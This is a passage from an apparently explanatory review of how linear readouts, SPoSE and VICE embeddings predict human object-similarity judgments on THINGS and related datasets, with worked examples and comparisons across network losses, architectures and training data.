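The last two forms have fewer distinct parameters than entries because the similarities depend only on WWᵀ. Rotating the transformed embeddings replaces W with WR, where R is a rotation matrix, but leaves every dot product the same because WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. The product WWᵀ is a symmetric 768 × 768 matrix, so it has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct entries.

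Peterson and colleagues knew of the full map, which Gershman and Tenenbaum had proposed in 2015 for the similarity of phrases, but they chose one weight per feature because it needed less data. With VGG's 4,096 features, a full map would have had about 8.4 million distinct parameters to fit to 7,140 averaged ratings.

But a diagonal map depends on which axes the network happens to use. Rotating the three embeddings in the earlier example by 45 degrees gives a = (1.06, 0.21), b = (0.71, −0.57) and c = (0.71, 0.71). The dot products are still 0.63, 0.90 and 0.10. With weights w₁ and w₂ on the new axes, however, the similarities become

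a · b = 0.75w₁ − 0.12w₂, a · c = 0.75w₁ + 0.15w₂

No non-negative weights can now make a and b more similar than a and c, so none can make c the odd one out. A full map can still make c the odd one out, because it can rotate the embeddings back before weighting them.

Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) object to Peterson's method in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*. They argue that a classifier's last layer can undo any rotation of the embedding before it, so the original axes are arbitrary and there is little reason to expect them to match properties that people care about. VGG's axes are not entirely arbitrary, because the network sets each unit's negative values to zero and so treats the units individually. But its training doesn't require a unit to correspond to one psychological property.

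In *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) adapted an idea Rumelhart and Todd used in 1993, passing the features through a narrow layer before comparing them. They fitted this layer to Peterson's similarity ratings, reducing VGG's 4,096 features to between 1 and 64 dimensions. The predictions improved little beyond 10 to 20 dimensions. For animals, six dimensions gave an R² of 0.60, about the same as using all the features unweighted, and the main direction of variation ran from non-mammals to mammals.

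A map with few output dimensions can still have many parameters. Mapping 4,096 features to six outputs takes 24,576 parameters, six times as many as a diagonal map. This may be one reason Jha and colleagues' maps, even with 64 dimensions, scored slightly below Peterson's new-image results on all six sets.

### Choices about birds

Attarian and colleagues collected choices instead of ratings. Their 208 photographs showed 16 bird species from four families. In some trials, people saw a query image and two reference images and picked the reference more like the query. In others, they picked the two references most like the query from a set of eight. Each eight-reference trial yields 12 comparisons, because both chosen images are judged more similar to the query than each of the other six. The full dataset has 112,784 comparisons.

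The researchers took embeddings from VGG16 and re-expressed them along their principal components, the directions in which the embeddings of 23,400 other bird photographs varied most. This gave the diagonal map less arbitrary axes. For a query q and a reference r, the similarity was

s(q, r) = z_qᵀ M z_r

where z is the re-expressed embedding and M is a square matrix. They converted the difference between the two references' similarities into a probability with the two-option version of the softmax, fitted M by maximising the likelihood of the choices, and reported accuracy. Random guessing would get 50%.

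On held-out comparisons, the original embeddings reached 67.8%. Peterson's method reached only 78.0%, even though the researchers chose its penalty to maximise its score on the test data. A general symmetric map (M = VᵀV, equivalent to a full W) beat the diagonal maps, and a map with no constraint on M did best, at 90.3%.

When the researchers held out whole images instead of comparisons, the ranking stayed the same but accuracy fell. The number of photographs helps explain the drop. If an embedding has more features than there are images, and no image's embedding is a weighted sum of the others, a full map can assign any similarity to each pair of those images. It could fit each pair of birds separately without capturing anything that applies to other birds.

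This also helps explain why Attarian and colleagues saw no drop in held-out accuracy as they made the maps larger, even though the largest had about 185 parameters per training comparison. For 208 images, the map's predictions depend on at most 43,056 similarities, even counting each pair in both directions, and there were about 90,000 training comparisons. A random split can also put some of the 12 comparisons from one trial in the training set and others in the test set, which would make the test easier. The 90.3% accuracy is therefore better evidence of how well a map can fill in judgments of images it was trained on than of how well it predicts judgments of new ones.

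### Asymmetric similarity

The unconstrained map allows the similarity of q to r to differ from that of r to q. For example, if M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and two images have embeddings x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), then s(x, y) = 1 but s(y, x) = 0. Human judgments can be asymmetric too. Attarian and colleagues give the example that people might judge North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea, because they think of leadership in the first case and size in the second.

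Attarian et al. conclude from the unconstrained map's advantage that people's judgments of the birds were asymmetric. However, the comparison does not isolate asymmetry, because the symmetric map had the form VᵀV, which rules out negative weights along any direction, while the unconstrained map allowed them. Negative weights may not have mattered much, since the diagonal map did slightly better without them, but a comparison with a symmetric map that allowed them would have tested asymmetry more directly.

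The odd-one-out task has no query image, so the two images in a pair have no order. Readouts for the THINGS choices use WWᵀ, which is always symmetric.

### Small and large datasets

Even one weight per feature can be too many for a small dataset. In *Words Are All You Need?*, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) tried Peterson's method on a wide range of networks, using three of the original image sets, 100 audio recordings and 100 video clips. The weights did not consistently improve the correlation with human ratings and sometimes lowered it, although they often helped with embeddings of written captions. Marjieh and colleagues called the performance unstable and left the fitted weights out of their main comparison.

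The ridge penalty helps explain how fitting can make a network's predictions worse. It pulls the weights towards zero, and as it gets stronger, their relative sizes come to depend on how strongly each feature on its own is associated with the ratings. A heavily penalized fit therefore does not return to the network's original similarities.

The THINGS data had more judgments and more images. A full map on 768 features has 295,296 distinct parameters, too few to set the similarity of each of the 1.7 million THINGS pairs separately. THINGS also had enough objects for Muttenthaler and colleagues to fit full maps on some and test them on others.

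Avitan and Golan compared the different forms of W on about 4.5 million THINGS choices. Averaged over their 20 networks, accuracy on held-out images was 43.2% with no fitting, 49.4% with a diagonal map, 55.7% with a thin map of 30 dimensions and 55.5% with a full map, which has many more parameters. The thin map beat the diagonal one for every network, whereas Jha and colleagues found the reverse with 120 images per set. The two studies used different tasks and scores, but this difference is what one would expect if mixing features helps only when there are enough data to learn how to mix them.

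## Embeddings learned from the choices alone: SPoSE and VICE

A linear readout that predicts about 55% of the THINGS choices could fall short of the ceiling because the network's features lack something people use, or because the model of choice, which gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, is too simple. One way to separate these explanations is to give each object its own vector of free parameters and fit the vectors directly to the choices, without a network. The result shows how much a fixed embedding can predict when no network's features limit it.

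### SPoSE

Zheng and colleagues introduced a model of this kind, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE). It uses no pixels and no object names. It is a table X with a row for each object and a column for each dimension. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their rows, and a softmax with T = 1 turns the similarities into choice probabilities. The fit looks for the table that minimises

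−Σ ln P(chosen pair) + λ Σ xᵢf, with every xᵢf ≥ 0

The first sum is the total negative log-likelihood of the training choices. The second is an L1 penalty that adds up every entry xᵢf, the value of object i on dimension f. It makes the table sparse by pushing many entries to zero, and λ sets its strength.

In an invented example with three dimensions (animal, metal and wood), a cat and a dog are both (2, 0, 0) and a candelabra is (0, 1, 0). The cat and the dog have a similarity of 4 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, so the candelabra is the odd one out with a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2) = 96%. If the candelabra is instead grouped with a knife at (0, 1.5, 0) and a table at (0, 0, 1.2), the knife and the candelabra have a similarity of 1.5, and the table is the odd one out with a probability of only 69%.

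The likelihood alone could not produce dimensions with such clear meanings, because rotating all the rows leaves every dot product, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. The penalty and the ban on negative values make some rotations better than others. An object at (1, 0) adds 1 to the penalty sum, but rotating it 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71) raises that to 1.41. Since no entry is negative, dimensions also cannot cancel each other out, and a larger value always means that the object has more of whatever that dimension represents.

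The L1 penalty also helps to set the number of dimensions. If two columns are identical, replacing them with one column scaled by √2 gives the same dot products but reduces the penalty for an object with the value v in both from 2v to about 1.41v. Similar columns therefore tend to merge, and the unused ones shrink towards zero. A penalty on squared entries would not have this effect, because it would be 2v² in both cases.

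Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept 49 after discarding those close to zero. The median object had non-zero values on 14 of them. To interpret the dimensions, the researchers predicted each one from properties that people had listed for the same objects in an earlier study. Some dimensions corresponded to categories such as animals, food, clothes and furniture, and others to properties such as being made of metal, being made of wood or being red. When the researchers repeated the fit from 11 other random starting points, they got 47 to 50 dimensions, and about 39 of these matched between any two runs with a correlation of at least 0.8. Most dimensions are therefore stable, but each run includes some that do not appear in another.

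### How much a fixed embedding can predict

On the repeated test triplets, SPoSE predicted 63.7% of the choices against a ceiling of 67.3%, which is 89% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The best text-derived vectors for the same concepts reached 49.3%. SPoSE assumes that each pair has a fixed similarity, so this assumption lowers accuracy by at most about 3.6 percentage points on random triplets. When a network's readout scores far below 64%, the assumption can explain only a small part of the gap to the ceiling.

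Random test triplets often contain pairs that also appeared in training, so Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test. They chose 48 objects from 48 different categories and collected two or three answers to each of the 17,296 possible triplets. They refitted SPoSE without any training triplet that contained two or more of these objects. SPoSE's accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 42.5% for the best text vectors. These triplets are harder partly because no two of the objects belong to similar categories. SPoSE's predictions of pairwise similarity, averaged over all third objects, correlated with the human values at 0.90, compared with 0.39 for the best text vectors.

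More data produced more dimensions but not higher accuracy. Hebart and colleagues refitted SPoSE to the larger THINGS release and got 66 dimensions, close to the number they had extrapolated from subsets of the first release. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as one that had combined "plant-related" and "green", and others were narrower, such as dessert instead of food. The 66-dimension model's accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.6% for the 49-dimension model. But in seven of eight other datasets, the larger model better predicted similarity ratings within categories such as animals or vehicles. Random triplets seldom contain three objects from one category, so this kind of improvement has little effect on overall accuracy.

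### VICE

SPoSE gives a single best value for each entry and doesn't show how certain it is. In the VICE paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues replace each entry with a normal distribution that has its own mean and standard deviation. VICE stands for Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings. Fitting it means minimising

E[average NLL] + (1/n) × KL(fitted distribution from prior)

where n is the number of training choices. The first term is the expected NLL when the entries are drawn at random from their distributions, with negative draws set to zero. The second is the KL divergence between these distributions and a prior, which describes what the entries should look like before any choices are seen.

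SPoSE's penalty is equivalent to an exponential prior, under which smaller values are always more likely than larger ones. But the entries of fitted SPoSE dimensions did not follow an exponential distribution, as many were close to zero and the rest were widely spread. VICE therefore uses a spike-and-slab prior, a mixture of a narrow normal distribution around zero and a wide one. This separates whether a dimension applies to an object from how strongly it applies.

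VICE uses the standard deviations to choose the number of dimensions. It keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have a value above zero with at least 95% probability, after a correction for testing many objects, whereas SPoSE uses a cut-off chosen by the researcher. On THINGS, VICE kept an average of 44 dimensions over 20 runs, compared with 52 for SPoSE, and a larger share of its dimensions reappeared in other runs (87% versus 81%).

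| Model and data | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SPoSE, first release (Zheng and colleagues) | 49 | 63.7% |
| SPoSE, first release (refitted for the VICE paper) | 52 on average | 63.7% |
| VICE, first release | 44 on average | 63.8% |
| SPoSE, larger release (Hebart and colleagues) | 66 | 64.1% |

The number of dimensions depends on the method and the amount of data but barely affects accuracy, so it is not an estimate of how many properties people use.

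VICE's probabilities were also only slightly closer to the human answers than SPoSE's, with a mean KL divergence of 0.100 compared with 0.103, and the difference was not statistically significant. These figures come from the same analysis as the doubtful value of 0.366 for guessing, so they are more reliable for comparing the two models than as absolute measures. The models also had similar accuracy on adjectives (55.9% for VICE and 56.2% for SPoSE) and on foods (69.3% and 69.8%), although VICE used only 5 dimensions for foods and SPoSE used 16.

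The results are so close partly because of the factor 1/n in the objective, which gives the prior little influence when there are over a million choices. With 5% of the training data, roughly 65,000 choices, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better. VICE is therefore most useful for smaller experiments.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also derive a bound on how many choices are enough. Suppose that there are m objects and d dimensions, and that every entry is rounded to one of k + 1 levels. There are then (k + 1)^(md) possible tables. If the number of training choices satisfies

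n ≥ [md ln(k + 1) + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new choices is less than ε above the error rate on the training choices. For 1,854 objects, 44 dimensions, five levels, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this requires about 6.6 million choices, more than THINGS contains. The bound has to hold for every possible table, so it is very cautious. In practice, both models came close to the ceiling with about a fifth as many.

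### Uses and limits

The most direct use of these embeddings is as a benchmark for linear readouts. Their accuracy of about 64% is a more realistic target than the noise ceiling, because a linear readout, like the embeddings, gives each pair of objects a fixed similarity. SPoSE and VICE still have an advantage over a readout tested on new images, because they were fitted to judgments of every object they are tested on.

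The embeddings can also substitute for human similarity judgments where few or none have been collected. An embedding predicts the choice for every THINGS triplet, including those nobody has judged. Averaging its probabilities for each pair of objects over every third object gives a complete table of pairwise similarities. Hebart and colleagues correlated behavioural similarities between objects with similarities in brain activity. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses the dimensions themselves to predict three people's brain responses to photographs. In their comparison of networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues use the dimensions to measure a network's accuracy concept by concept.

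VICE can also estimate how a larger group would have split its answers on a triplet with only one recorded answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues use such probabilities as soft training targets in their work on abstraction levels. A network trained on these targets learns partly from VICE's model of human choices, including any errors in that model, rather than only from the choices themselves.

Neither model can make predictions for an object that nobody has judged, because the table has no row for it. Nor can they make predictions for a new photograph of a familiar object, such as a red car when the original was white. Extending the method to other stimuli requires a new experiment. *Core dimensions of human material perception*, for example, collected over 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions. A readout on a frozen network can make a prediction for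 any image, which is the main reason to use one even if it is less accurate on the original objects.

### The same method applied to a network

SPoSE and VICE need only choices, so researchers can also fit them to choices computed from a network. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* does this with VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. The researchers took embeddings of 24,102 THINGS photographs, 13 per object, from the layer before the output. For 20 million random triplets, they recorded the pair with the largest dot product as the network's choice. They fitted VICE separately to these choices and to the 4.7 million human choices.

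The two embeddings had a similar number of dimensions, 70 for the network and 68 for people, but differed more in content. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, classified each one as mainly visual, mainly semantic, mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated the human embedding, while the network had more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learned from captions. Predicting the dimensions from text vectors gave a similar pattern, so the result does not rest only on the raters' judgment.

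Even dimensions that seemed to match were not equivalent. The best-matching pairs correlated at up to 0.80, but on one animal dimension the network gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Overall, the two tables of pairwise similarities had a Pearson correlation of 0.55.

The researchers also removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted choice probabilities changed. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for the human choices, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for the network's. People and the network sometimes made the same choice based on different dimensions. Accuracy counts these matching choices as correct, so it can overstate how similar the underlying representations are.

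The network processes the whole photograph, while people were told to focus on the object, but this instruction seems to have had little effect on their choices. When the researchers gave 300 triplets to two new groups, people told to consider the entire image chose much like those told to focus on the object. Another difference is that the network's embedding covers 13 photographs of each object, while the human one covers only one. This may have brought out more visual variation in the network, but it would not explain why the bias was smaller in CLIP.

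The study used VGG-16's own dot products, without fitting a readout to human data. It therefore shows which properties contribute most to the network's similarities, not which ones a linear map could recover. A readout could improve the match to human judgments by giving less weight to visual features and more to semantic ones.

### Dimensions shared by many networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extended this approach to 162 networks. They did not simulate choices. For each network, they computed the similarity of every pair among 22,248 THINGS photographs as

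S_ij = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where zᵢ is the embedding of image i and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then looked for a non-negative table W with 50 columns such that WWᵀ was as close as possible to S. As in SPoSE, each image has a row of non-negative values whose dot products approximate the similarities.

To measure how universal a dimension is, the researchers matched the dimensions of each pair of networks one to one and computed the squared cosine similarity of each match. They corrected this for chance and averaged it over all the other networks. A score of 1 would mean that every other network has the same dimension. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Online raters could find no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions they saw, but in only 4% of the most universal ones, which were mostly semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual.

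The researchers then used each network to predict 4.58 million human choices from the cosine similarities between its 50-dimensional rows, without fitting to human data. Networks with more universal dimensions were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.76. When the researchers split each network's dimensions in half by universality, the more universal half predicted 42% of the choices on average and the other half 37%. The less universal dimensions contributed about as much to the networks' own similarities, so they were not less accurate simply because they contributed less.

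Some networks in the set were trained on narrow tasks, such as removing noise from images or estimating depth. These had few universal dimensions, so they could account for much of the correlation if they also predict human choices poorly. Universality also depends on which networks are in the set, and 64 of the 162 are ImageNet classifiers. Leaving out whole families of networks mostly preserved the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.83).

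Mahner and colleagues also compared nine networks with versions trained further to match human similarity judgments. The further training raised average accuracy from 48.0% to 57.9% and made eight of the nine networks more universal. This result fits the idea that networks share the dimensions people use, but it doesn't show that making a network more universal would by itself improve its predictions.

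Neither a network's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how universal its dimensions were. The evidence on training objectives is less clear. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. Another comparison covered nine networks trained on the same 15 million captioned images. Some learned from the images alone, some by matching images to captions, and some by both methods. The networks trained only to match images to captions scored lowest on universality, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few networks, only a very large difference would have been significant.

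## Linear probes on THINGS: the comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared 78 networks on the THINGS choices in a paper at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations. Some of the networks differ almost only in their loss function, the quantity that training minimises. Others differ only in their architecture, the type and arrangement of their layers. Comparing these networks can show the effect of each factor. Many of the remaining networks also differ in their training images, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

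*An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) applied Muttenthaler and colleagues' zero-shot measure to networks that generate images, and *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used their accuracy measure and NLL loss.

### Fitting and scoring the readout

For each frozen network, Muttenthaler and colleagues fit a full square matrix W that multiplies every embedding x. They use dot products and a softmax with T = 1, and minimise

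−(1/n) Σ ln P(chosen pair) + λ‖W‖²

where n is the number of training choices and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W.

W starts with small random entries. The researchers adjust it with Adam, a form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001. Fitting ends after 100 passes through the training triplets, or sooner if performance on held-out triplets has hardly changed for ten passes. For each network, they try five values of λ between 0.0001 and 1 and choose one by cross-validation.

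The researchers train W on NLL but rank the networks by accuracy. They report no held-out NLL for any network, and ranking by it could give a different order. In one appendix, they use the networks' probabilities to compute how uncertain each network's prediction is for every THINGS triplet, before any fitting, and compare this with VICE's uncertainty. No network's uncertainty had a strong positive correlation with VICE's, so the unfitted networks' uncertainty was a poor guide to which triplets people would disagree about.

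### Why the split is by object

ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has 2,048 features in its embedding, more than the number of THINGS objects. As with the bird photographs, a full map can therefore fit the training images without capturing anything that applies to other images. A readout tested on new triplets of the same objects could approach VICE's accuracy of 64% even if the embeddings were random numbers.

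This is why Muttenthaler and colleagues test on objects held out from training and drop every triplet that mixes training and test objects. Training on a mixed triplet would fit W to a test image, and testing on one could include a pair already used to fit W.

This discards most of the data. If a share f of the objects is in the training group, a random triplet falls entirely within that group with probability f³ and entirely within the test group with probability (1 − f)³. The share discarded is

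1 − f³ − (1 − f)³ = 3f(1 − f)

| Objects used for training | Training triplets | Test triplets | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/8 (183,000) | 1/8 (183,000) | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 8/27 (433,000) | 1/27 (54,000) | 2/3 |
| 3/4 | 27/64 (616,000) | 1/64 (23,000) | 9/16 |

An equal split gives the largest test set but discards the most triplets. The researchers tried splits into two to five parts, found that three and four gave the best probing results, and chose three because it left more than twice as many test triplets as four.

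They describe only these two groups of objects, so they seem to have used the test objects to choose λ and the stopping point as well. That would make the accuracies too high, but probably only slightly, because there were five values of λ and tens of thousands of test triplets.

### What the penalty removes

Besides making the predictions less confident, the penalty removes some directions of the embedding and keeps others. To see which, suppose that W keeps only one direction, given by a vector u of length 1, and multiplies it by c. The similarity of images i and j is then c²(u · xᵢ)(u · xⱼ). When c is small, the NLL of a trial is close to ln 3 minus the amount by which the chosen pair's similarity exceeds the average of the three. The quantity to minimise is then about

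ln 3 + c²(λ − a)

Here a is the product (u · xᵢ)(u · xⱼ) for the chosen pair, minus the mean of that product over the three pairs, averaged over all trials. If a is greater than λ, increasing c from zero improves the fit; otherwise, the best value of c is zero.

For example, suppose that u · x is 1 for animals and 0 for everything else. Triplets with exactly two animals are the only ones that affect a, because in all others the three products are equal. If 5% of triplets have exactly two animals and people pair them 90% of the time, then

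a = 0.05 × (0.90 − 1/3) = 0.028

The probe keeps this direction at λ = 0.01 but removes it at λ = 0.1. It can therefore lose a property that matters in only a few triplets, even if people use that property consistently. The threshold also depends on the scale of the embedding, since doubling every embedding quadruples a. This is one reason to choose λ separately for each network.

The penalty pulls W towards zero, so it also does nothing to preserve distinctions that the THINGS choices don't test. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) examined a map of this kind on a CLIP network and found that only 12.2% of ImageNet validation images kept the same nearest neighbour after the transformation.

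### Choice of layer

For networks trained to classify ImageNet, the researchers considered both the penultimate layer, which they call the embedding, and the layer of logits, the scores from which the network computes the probability of each category. The logits always gave higher zero-shot accuracy in networks trained with the ordinary softmax loss, but the penultimate layer was often better in networks trained with other losses.

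After probing, the penultimate layer was nearly always better, and some algebra suggests why. The logits are z = Vx + b, where V and b are the weights and biases of the last layer. Any map U applied to the logits gives

Uz = UVx + Ub

Apart from the constant Ub, this is a linear map on x. A readout on the penultimate layer can therefore reproduce almost anything that a readout on the logits can, and it can also use information that the last layer discards.

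The zero-shot scores in the paper's main list are for the better of the two layers, while the probed scores are always for the embedding. The difference between the two scores therefore sometimes reflects a change of layer as well as the effect of W.

### ImageNet accuracy

Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and zero-shot accuracy on the human choices was only 0.099. After probing, it was 0.222 according to the main text, or 0.213 according to an appendix. Better classifiers are therefore generally not much better at predicting human choices.

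The researchers checked whether the triplet format could be responsible. They built 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images in 20 broad categories. Two images in each triplet shared a broad category and the third did not, so each triplet had a correct answer. Accuracy on this task had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy, so networks that classify well tend to solve triplets that depend on category labels, and human choices evidently depend on something else as well.

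### Different losses, one architecture

The networks that differ in their loss come from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, who trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses. Several are versions of the ordinary softmax loss with an added penalty or other restriction. Sigmoid loss treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, and cosine softmax scores a category by the angle between the embedding and that category's weights. These are Muttenthaler and colleagues' results:

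| Loss | ImageNet | Zero-shot | Probed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| Softmax with dropout | 77.4% | 51.3% | 55.4% |
| Softmax with a stronger last-layer penalty | 77.8% | 52.6% | 56.2% |
| Softmax with label smoothing | 77.6% | 45.8% | 55.5% |
| Softmax with a logit penalty | 77.7% | 47.7% | 54.2% |
| Softmax with normalised logits | 77.8% | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
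| Sigmoid | 78.2% | 44.7% | 55.3% |
| Squared error | 77.1% | 41.0% | 49.9% |

The networks classify ImageNet about equally well, but their zero-shot accuracies span 11.8 percentage points. Probing reduces this range to 6.9 points, and most of the remaining range is due to squared error. Without squared error, probing reduces the range from 8.1 points to 2.5.

A network trained with label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, scores five points below one trained with ordinary softmax zero-shot, but after probing the difference is less than half a point. Its embedding evidently contained most of the relevant information, but its raw similarities gave some of it the wrong weight. The squared-error network also improved by nearly nine points but stayed well behind the others, so a linear map could not make up for what the network lacked.

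Kornblith, Chen and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses had similar representations in most layers and diverged only in the last third. The layer that Muttenthaler and colleagues probe is therefore among those that the loss affects most. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues also tuned the settings of each loss separately and found that those settings could change the embedding a great deal, so each row of the table describes one tuned version of a loss.

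Cosine softmax predicted human choices best but was among the worst losses for transfer to other classification tasks. A linear classifier on its frozen features identified car models with 36.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for ordinary softmax. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues attribute poor transfer to embeddings in which images of the same category lie very close together and are hard to tell apart. Random THINGS triplets seldom depend on differences within a category, so losing this detail may have little effect on predictions of human choices. However, squared error was the worst loss for both transfer and predicting human choices, so poor transfer doesn't by itself imply good predictions.

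### Different architectures, one loss

To compare architectures trained with the same data and loss, Muttenthaler and colleagues used 16 networks from *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018). Kornblith and colleagues had retrained every architecture on ImageNet with the softmax loss and without the extra regularisation that public versions often include. ImageNet accuracy ranges from 71.7% to 80.8% across these networks, but accuracy on the human choices ranges only from 50.4% to 51.7% zero-shot and from 55.0% to 56.1% with probes.

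Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that architecture has no effect, although their published accuracies show a weak trend. Among the 16 networks, accuracy on the human choices correlates with ImageNet accuracy at about 0.67 zero-shot and 0.74 after probing, far higher than across all 78 networks. But a ten-point difference in ImageNet accuracy corresponds to a difference of only about one point on the human choices, so for practical purposes the conclusion holds within this group.

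After probing, the loss still matters more than the architecture, but the gap is also smaller than the zero-shot results suggest. With squared error excluded, changing the loss makes a difference of up to 2.5 points, and changing the architecture makes a difference of up to 1.1.

All 16 networks are convolutional, so the comparison does not cover vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. The six transformers trained on the standard version of ImageNet reached 47.0% to 51.4% after probing, well below the convolutional networks. Their training settings also differed, so the architecture may not explain the gap. CLIP provides a better comparison because its developers trained both types on the same captioned images. Its five convolutional networks reached 59.9% to 61.1% after probing and its three transformers 60.5% to 60.7%, so the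 type of architecture made almost no difference there.

### Self-supervised objectives

The seven self-supervised networks are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without labels:

| Network | Type of objective | ImageNet | Zero-shot | Probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| MoCo-v2 | Contrastive | 66.4% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| SwAV | Non-contrastive | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
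| VICReg | Non-contrastive | 73.2% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| Barlow Twins | Non-contrastive | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| RotNet | Predict an image's rotation | 54.9% | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| Jigsaw | Solve jigsaw puzzles | 48.6% | 39.6% | 50.1% |

The three non-contrastive networks compare altered versions of an image, as SimCLR and MoCo-v2 do, but they do not use other images as negative examples. They classify ImageNet better than the contrastive networks but predict human choices less accurately. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that contrasting an image with others improves the match to human judgments.

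The published accuracies do not support the claim in their appendix that probing reduced the differences among these five networks, or the claim that it left all five well ahead of RotNet and Jigsaw. On average, the contrastive networks lead the non-contrastive ones by 5.2 points both before and after probing, and after probing the non-contrastive networks are barely ahead of RotNet and Jigsaw. VICReg and Barlow Twins have identical scores to two decimal places in both columns, which may be a copying error.

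The contrastive advantage is therefore one of the larger effects that remain after a linear readout. However, the comparison is between only two contrastive networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, and three others. The weights for SimCLR and MoCo-v2 came from one software library, while those for the other three came from their developers' own releases, so differences in training length or image augmentation could account for part of the advantage.

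### Network size

Muttenthaler and colleagues found no relationship between a network's number of parameters and its accuracy on the human choices. For instance, VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers all score between 55.8% and 55.9% after probing.

Among the downloaded ResNets, accuracy seems to fall with depth, from 55.0% with 18 layers to 50.7% with 152. This fall probably comes from their training settings, because the retrained ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers all score between 55.9% and 56.1%.

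As CLIP's convolutional networks get larger, their zero-shot accuracy falls at every step, from 52.8% to 47.6%, while their probed accuracy rises at every step, from 59.9% to 61.1%. Across all ten image-text networks, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.9 between ImageNet accuracy and probed accuracy, though the probed accuracies span only 1.3 points. Larger image-text networks thus seem to contain slightly more of the information people use to judge similarity, even though their raw similarities usually match people's choices less well.

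Later experiments in which people learn tasks from images do find that a network's size and training data matter. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.61 between networks' scores on such tasks and their probed accuracy on THINGS, so the two measures can rank networks differently.

### Training data

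The clearest evidence on training data comes from four transformers, each with two versions that have the same architecture and loss. One version was trained on the standard ImageNet set, which has 1,000 categories, and the other on the larger ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000.

| Transformer | Zero-shot, 1,000 categories | Zero-shot, 21,000 | Probed, 1,000 categories | Probed, 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
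| ViT-S/32 | 40.3% | 46.2% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 37.5% | 44.7% | 47.0% | 56.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 38.3% | 44.6% | 50.5% | 56.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 51.4% | 51.3% |

After probing, three of the four gain between 6 and 10 points from the larger set, and the fourth, the largest transformer, gains nothing. The gains only bring the transformers level with the best convolutional networks trained on the standard set. The larger set has more images and more categories, and the augmentation and regularisation may differ too, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

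The choice of training images can also lower accuracy. EcoSet, another collection of natural images, was meant to yield networks closer to human perception than ImageNet does. After probing, AlexNet reached 51.3% when trained on EcoSet and 53.8% when trained on ImageNet. VGG-16 reached 53.6% with EcoSet and 55.9% with ImageNet.

Networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images had the highest probed scores. The image-text networks CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC scored 59.9% to 61.2%. ViT-G/14, a very large transformer trained to label JFT-3B, a private Google collection of about three billion images in roughly 30,000 categories, scored 61.2%. That is about 82% of the way from guessing to the ceiling, while the best network trained on the standard ImageNet set got 69% of the way.

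ViT-G/14 learned from labels alone and did as well as the best image-text networks, so captions are not necessary for a score of 61%. Captions could still help when the images are the same, but the study cannot show whether they do, because no two of its networks learned from the same images, one with captions and one without. For example, the smallest CLIP network scores 3.9 points higher than the retrained ResNet-50, but the two differ in both objective and data.

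Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more training data would close the remaining three-point gap to VICE, and they suggest that further progress may require other kinds of supervision during training. The image-text networks learned from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but this sixteenfold difference came with a gain of little more than one point. However, part of the gap to VICE may exist because VICE was fitted to judgments of every test object. Later simulations also cast doubt on rankings of probed networks, because a flexible W can make quite different networks predict the same choices about equally well.

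### Transfer to other judgments

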